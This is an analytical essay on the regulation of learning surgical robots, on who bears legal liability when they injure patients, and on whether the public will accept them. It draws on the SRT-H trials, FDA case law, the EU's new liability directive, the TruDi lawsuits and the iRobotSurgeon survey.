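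Eight successes are impressive for a robot that learned from video and recorded movements, but they can't establish that it is safe. A robot that fails in three operations out of ten still has about a 6% chance of completing eight in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 operations without a failure.

A regulator would also want to know what the training data left out. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the tissues because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. A surgeon can't exclude such patients, and they are the ones in whom it is easiest to cut the wrong tube. People had already dissected the tissue to expose both tubes. The tissue did not move with breathing, and bleeding was simulated only once, with red dye in one demonstration. Two research assistants without clinical jobs recorded the data after a surgical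 resident trained them, and one of them recorded 31 of the 34 gallbladders.

The condition of the individual robot also matters. The team recorded one of the tissues with a wrist camera mounted upside down. They could correct the data afterwards, but a robot in a hospital would have to detect the fault before it moved. A regulator would need to know how far a camera can shift before performance suffers, and whether the robot stops when that happens.

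The *SRT-H* (2025) team writes on its project page that human interventions should ideally help the system improve over time. If a company sold such a robot and retrained it on surgeons' corrections, it would have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones, in case the robot had become better at difficult cases but worse at easy ones. The company would have to keep the test cases out of the training data. It would also have to test the two networks together, because a change in the first network's instructions could put the second in situations that were new to it. Someone would also need to check the surgeons' corrections, since the robot could learn bad habits from them.

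A change control plan could reasonably cover retraining on more gallbladders with ordinary anatomy if the robot passed a fixed set of tests each time. Moving to a different operation or removing the supervising surgeon should require a new submission. Abnormal anatomy is harder to classify because the operation would be the same, but the robot would face a danger that its original tests had excluded.

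Simulation could make repeated testing cheaper. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a way to test surgical robot software in an AI-generated video world, with explicit pass criteria. To pass the first clipping task, for example, the robot has to pull the gallbladder, close the clip on the duct, leave it there and return to its starting position. Trials count as failures if the simulated physics goes wrong in a way that affects the outcome. A regulator would still need evidence that robots doing better in the simulation also do better on real tissue.

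On the editorial's scale, SRT-H is probably at Level 2, because a person starts a defined task and the robot carries it out. The problem of approving a learning robot therefore arises well before anyone builds one that might need a medical licence. There is still some time to solve it, because autonomous surgery "remains largely confined to academic research", according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026). However, a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong has reported tests of a learned system in live animals, in the university's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025).

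### Proposals from surgeons and researchers

Granados and colleagues proposed standard protocols for adaptive devices in *Frontiers in Science* in May 2026, covering updates, tests and the patients each device is for. Regulators would make spot checks. Companies would have to keep an audit trail and run automatic checks that catch drift early. The databases where hospitals report device failures would get new categories for problems such as drift and unstable algorithms. Like several other researchers, they think more autonomous robots may have to move to Class III.

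Together, these measures would cover much of what a change control plan misses, because they continue after the update is on the market. Spot checks are probably the most valuable, since they don't rely on the company to evaluate its own product. Granados and colleagues do not say how far performance would have to fall before a regulator stopped a robot, or who would pay for the checks.

The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) has not settled its position. Its paper by Guzman and colleagues is a working draft from September 2025 that still contains a co-author's comments. Guzman and colleagues argue that surgical AI needs stricter rules than diagnostic software because a surgeon can't undo a wrong cut. They propose three risk tiers and recommend change control plans at every tier. The top tier would require De Novo or PMA, and randomised trials.

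The tiers need work because Guzman and colleagues put "semi-autonomous" systems in the top tier but semi-autonomous instruments that need human oversight in the middle one, and SRT-H could fit either. The draft also calls for continuous performance monitoring. Daniel Hashimoto, the co-author who commented on it, asked whether this meant constant monitoring or regular checks, which could lead to very different results for a robot that changes between operations.

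Guzman and colleagues suggest that medical societies help choose the measures that companies and the FDA use, such as whether the software correctly recognises when a surgeon has exposed the duct and artery well enough to cut safely. This is more practical than the editorial's suggestion because it uses surgeons' expertise without requiring their societies to license robots, which they have no legal power to do.

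### Loss of skill among surgeons

Yang and colleagues expected specialists to spend more time on diagnosis and decisions as robots took over the physical work. They warned that dexterity and basic surgical skills might decline, with consequences for training and accreditation. Such a decline would weaken the main safeguard at Levels 2 to 4, a human who can step in. A surgeon who rarely clips an artery by hand may have to do it when the robot has failed and the patient is bleeding. Granados and colleagues want action to preserve baseline manual skills, but they give no measurements of how quickly surgeons lose them.

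The best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

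The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workloads might explain part of the fall. It also measured how well doctors notice things rather than their manual skill. This is a concern because the editorial predicts that judgement is the part of the work doctors will keep.

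## Who answers for harm, and how much risk patients will accept

A surgeon who uses a robot still has legal responsibility for the operation. Pai, Jeyaraman and colleagues report in *In the Hands of a Robot* (2023) that courts have mostly treated surgical robots as tools and expected surgeons to check what the robot proposes to do. Yang and colleagues described the surgeon's position similarly in their 2017 editorial, writing that at Levels 1 to 4 the treating physician is "still in control to a significant extent".

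They drew no conclusion about responsibility from this. But if responsibility goes with control, the surgeon would remain largely responsible up to Level 4, while at Level 5 it would be unclear which person, if any, was responsible.

Their own definitions make this hard to defend. A Level 3 surgical robot can work "without close oversight", so the surgeon may not be watching when it makes a mistake. A Level 4 robot makes medical decisions, which is more than filling in the details of a command. The comparison with a resident doesn't help much either. A patient can sue a careless resident as well as the attending surgeon. A robot has no money and courts can't hold it liable, so replacing the resident with a robot leaves the patient one fewer person to sue.

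### Malpractice and product liability

O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues write in *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence* that, under current law, the manufacturer is liable if the robot was defective, the operator if someone misused it or made a medical error, and the person who maintains or adjusts it if poor maintenance caused the failure.

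A patient who sues the surgeon for malpractice has to show that the surgeon fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused the injury. When a robot does the cutting, a court would have to ask whether a competent surgeon would have noticed the mistake in time to stop it. If the robot cuts the wrong duct in half a second, a competent surgeon probably wouldn't have, and the patient would have to find fault with an earlier decision, such as using the robot at all or approving its plan.

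A claim against the manufacturer is a product liability claim. The patient has to show a defect in the robot's design, manufacture or warnings. Under strict liability, which many US states apply to at least some of these claims, the patient doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

The case for moving responsibility to the manufacturer gets stronger as the robot makes more of the decisions. The manufacturer designed the system that makes them, can correct a fault in every robot it has sold, and can spread the cost of injuries through its prices. But responsibility doesn't move automatically, because surgeons can still choose the wrong patient and hospitals can still let untrained surgeons use the robot. Pai and colleagues point out that it's also often hard to tell whether a robot malfunctioned or a surgeon misused it.

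O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest a flight recorder, like an aircraft's, that stores what the robot sensed and did. This would settle some disputes, such as whether the surgeon pressed the stop button. It would be less useful for a robot that runs on a neural network, since a complete record of the network's internal state may still not explain why the robot cut where it did.

Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, propose dividing responsibility in advance through "Robo-Terms", modelled on the Incoterms that traders use to allocate duties in international sales. Clear terms could reduce arguments between a hospital and a manufacturer, but they wouldn't bind the patient, who has not signed the contract and would still have to decide whom to sue.

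### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

US manufacturers also benefit from the learned intermediary doctrine. A company normally has to warn the people its product might hurt, but the maker of a medical product can meet this duty by adequately warning the doctor, who then decides whether the product suits the patient and explains the risks.

A case about the da Vinci robot shows how far this protection goes. In 2008 a urologist in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci. The urologist had done two such operations with a supervisor, and this was the first without one. The robot's maker, Intuitive Surgical, had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had already had three lower abdominal surgeries. The surgeon tore Taylor's rectal wall, and Taylor never fully recovered.

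The doctors and the hospital settled, and a jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), decided five weeks before the editorial appeared, the Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial. It held that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, and that warning the surgeon did not fulfill that duty.

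The ruling applies only in Washington State and concerns a robot that a surgeon steers throughout, but its reasoning also matters for more autonomous robots. The doctrine assumes that a doctor stands between the company and the patient and uses independent judgment. That assumption is weaker when the robot makes the judgment, and at Level 5 there may be no doctor to warn. The hospital would still decide whether to buy the robot and which patients it may treat, so it could become the most important recipient of warnings.

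### Strict approval can protect the manufacturer

The FDA's approval route also affects whether a patient can sue. Under a federal rule called pre-emption, states cannot impose safety requirements for medical devices beyond or different from the federal ones. The rule covers court judgments as well as state statutes, because a judgment that a design was unsafe effectively requires a different design.

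The main case on PMA is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after a doctor inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. The catheter had PMA, and the justices held, eight to one, that this barred state-law claims challenging its safety or effectiveness. A patient can still bring a "parallel" claim alleging that the company broke the FDA's rules, for example by building the device differently from the approved design.

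The justices had reached a different result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which concerned a device cleared through 510(k). They reasoned that finding a device equivalent to an older one does not set safety requirements for it, so state claims for negligence and strict liability could go ahead. Neither case concerned De Novo, which falls awkwardly between 510(k) and PMA because reviewers judge the device's own risk but demand less than they do for PMA.

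This creates a problem for proposals to put more autonomous robots through PMA. The manufacturer would gain protection from lawsuits just as the surgeon's control shrank. At Level 4, the patient might only be able to sue the surgeon for malpractice, even though the surgeon had made few of the decisions. At Level 5, the patient might only be able to sue the hospital, unless the company had broken FDA rules.

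Writing for the majority, Justice Scalia defended the protection by arguing that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that Congress had passed the law to protect patients after dangerous devices hurt many of them, and that it had provided no other compensation for people injured by an approved device. Scalia's argument supports leaving the choice of design to the FDA, but it doesn't explain why the injured patient should bear the cost. Lawmakers could cover that cost separately through a compensation fund.

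The manufacturer of a robot that keeps learning might lose some of this protection. The majority relied on the requirement that a company make a PMA device with almost no deviation from the approved design. If a robot had changed its own behaviour since approval, a patient's lawyer could argue that the FDA never approved the version that caused the injury. With a change control plan, the manufacturer could reply that the FDA had authorised the method of updating.

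The European Union is making claims against manufacturers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older rules still cover robots sold before then. Under the directive, patients must prove a defect, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces. Regulatory approval doesn't block a claim, whereas PMA can in the United States.

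### A lawsuit over AI in the operating room

Two lawsuits in Texas show how these disputes may look in practice. They concern TruDi, a navigation system rather than a robot, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes what followed.

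In 2022, a surgeon inflated a small balloon to widen one of Erin Ralph's sinuses. The same surgeon performed the same kind of operation on Donna Fernihough in 2023. Both patients had a stroke, and both allege that a carotid artery was injured and that TruDi's AI contributed. Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the system. Acclarent's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. Both lawsuits were ongoing in February 2026.

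The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the AI was added, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. These figures don't prove that the AI was at fault, because the reports are unconfirmed, several can describe one incident, and hospitals may have used the system more often in the later period. The FDA has also posted a recall notice about TruDi displaying the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, in the wrong place. The two lawsuits involve balloons rather than curettes, so the notice isn't direct evidence for either patient.

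### Whom the public blames

In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public about cases like these. In their iRobotSurgeon survey, 2,191 people from 78 countries read five short stories in which a patient came to harm and chose who was most responsible in each: the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else.

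| What happened | Whom respondents blamed most |
|---|---|
| A surgeon operating a robot from another country cuts a major blood vessel | That surgeon, 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope gives the surgeon wrong information, and a blood vessel is cut | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A robot misplaces a spinal screw that the surgeon had planned correctly | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
| A robot plans and performs a hip replacement that a surgeon recommended; it succeeds technically, but the pain gets worse | Surgeon, 45.6% |
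| A robot using its own new technique for pancreatic cancer can't manage a complication | Manufacturer, 36.7%; surgeon, 33.4%; hospital, 23.3% |

Respondents mostly agreed on who was to blame when a surgeon made a mistake or a machine clearly failed. They disagreed about the last story, in which a third blamed the surgeon even though Jamjoom and colleagues meant the robot to have made every decision.

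That third is less surprising given that a surgeon refers the patient for the procedure in the story. Respondents may have thought this important human decision was a bad one. Besides the robot's autonomy, the hip story also differs from the spinal one in that nothing obviously malfunctions. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of a more autonomous robot from the effect of a less obvious error.

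The survey also measures blame, which is not the same as legal liability, and respondents could not divide the blame between several parties as a court might. It used a convenience sample of volunteers, who passed the survey around their social networks, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid a dollar each. Respondents were more likely than the public to be male, highly educated and medically trained. Jamjoom and colleagues used their own three-level scale (human-controlled, robot-assisted and autonomous), so their Level 3 is not the same as the editorial's.

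### The moral crumple zone

Jamjoom and colleagues thought their results supported Madeleine Elish's worry about machines that share control with people. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an accident and protecting the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

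A surgeon supervising a Level 4 robot could easily end up in this position. O'Sullivan and colleagues ask why a human would need to stay involved if the AI can take control, "other than to provide responsibility". A hospital might keep a surgeon in the room mainly to have someone to blame for an injury, even though the surgeon could do little to prevent it.

The survey gives only mixed support to this idea. The surgeon was supervising in both the hip and spinal stories, yet most people blamed the manufacturer in the spinal one. Research on self-driving cars is also mixed. Jamjoom and colleagues cite a study by Awad and others in which people put more blame on the human driver when a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes. But Pai and colleagues describe the opposite bias, in which people judge a crash more harshly when the car was driving itself, blame the automation and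 its makers more, and would award the victim more money.

These findings are compatible. Awad's is about how people divide blame within one accident, while the bias that Pai and colleagues describe is about how severely people judge an automated accident compared with an ordinary one. A surgeon could therefore get an unfair share of the blame while the manufacturer also faced larger claims than it would for a conventional instrument.

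### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described a different danger in 2004, that nobody might be responsible. People normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because that person could control it and predict what it would do. If a machine learns for itself, neither may have been able to predict the harm it causes, so blaming either seems unfair. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. The European Parliament accepted similar reasoning in February 2017, a month before the editorial, and asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused.

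O'Sullivan and colleagues reject the argument. They point out that designers set the limits and goals of a robot's learning. Some of the Go program AlphaGo's moves astonished experts, but nobody was surprised that its goal was to win. In their view, a robot that behaves unpredictably enough to hurt someone is unsafe and therefore defective, so the manufacturer should pay. They also oppose electronic personhood, mainly because it could let the manufacturer escape responsibility.

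Their reply works well for a robot that does something bizarre, but less well for one that still sometimes fails despite being safer than surgeons. Suppose surgeons injure two patients in a hundred during an operation and a robot injures one. The injured patient may be unable to show a defect, since the robot is better than the alternative, or to show that any person was careless. This kind of gap already exists, because patients who suffer a complication under a careful human surgeon often get no compensation either, but in those cases a court can examine the surgeon's care.

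The public doesn't seem to accept such a gap readily. People wrote that nobody was responsible in only about 3% of the iRobotSurgeon answers, though the survey listed three parties to choose from, which encouraged them to name someone.

### Should patients trust a better robot?

Yang and colleagues left open whether to trust fully autonomous robots that prove superior to humans. The answer depends largely on what "superior" means. A robot could have a lower average complication rate than surgeons and still be worse for patients with unusual anatomy, who would be right to refuse it. Patients might also reasonably prefer a surgeon to a slightly safer robot if they would receive no compensation for an injury caused by the robot.

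Superiority is also hard to prove. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 publications on the ethics of existing surgical robots. Several reviewed authors doubted whether there was good evidence that robotic surgery gives better results than conventional surgery, despite millions of robotic operations. A company claiming that its autonomous robot outperforms surgeons would need better trials than those for today's robots.

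The organisers of the Hamlyn Symposium debate *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* warned that informed consent may become a formality if neither surgeon nor patient can explain why a system acts as it does. Requiring such an explanation seems too strict as a general rule, since patients accept drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. But they do need to know how often the robot fails, in which patients, and whether a surgeon could take over.

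### Self-driving cars and acceptance of risk

Yang and colleagues also expected people to accept more risk from autonomous medical robots as self-driving cars and other autonomous machines became common. They gave no evidence for this. People who ride in driverless cars every week would plausibly find a robot surgeon less strange, but they might still not accept the risk of it injuring them.

The bias that Pai and colleagues describe counts somewhat against the prediction. If people judge accidents more harshly when a machine was in control, a few well-publicised crashes of self-driving cars could make them less tolerant of autonomous robots in general. But much of that research asks people to imagine accidents, and they may react differently once self-driving cars are common.

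Patients also have less chance than car passengers to learn from experience. A passenger can take a short trip, see that it goes well and try a longer one, but a patient may have a particular operation only once, under anaesthetic, and can't easily judge how well the robot did it. Pai and colleagues report that people often assume "robotic surgery" means a machine operating by itself, so their willingness to have it today is poor evidence of how they feel about real autonomy.

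A good test would be to ask the same people over several years, in cities with and without driverless taxis, what complication rate they would accept from a surgeon and from an autonomous robot. If Yang and colleagues are right, the difference between the two rates should shrink faster in the cities with driverless taxis.
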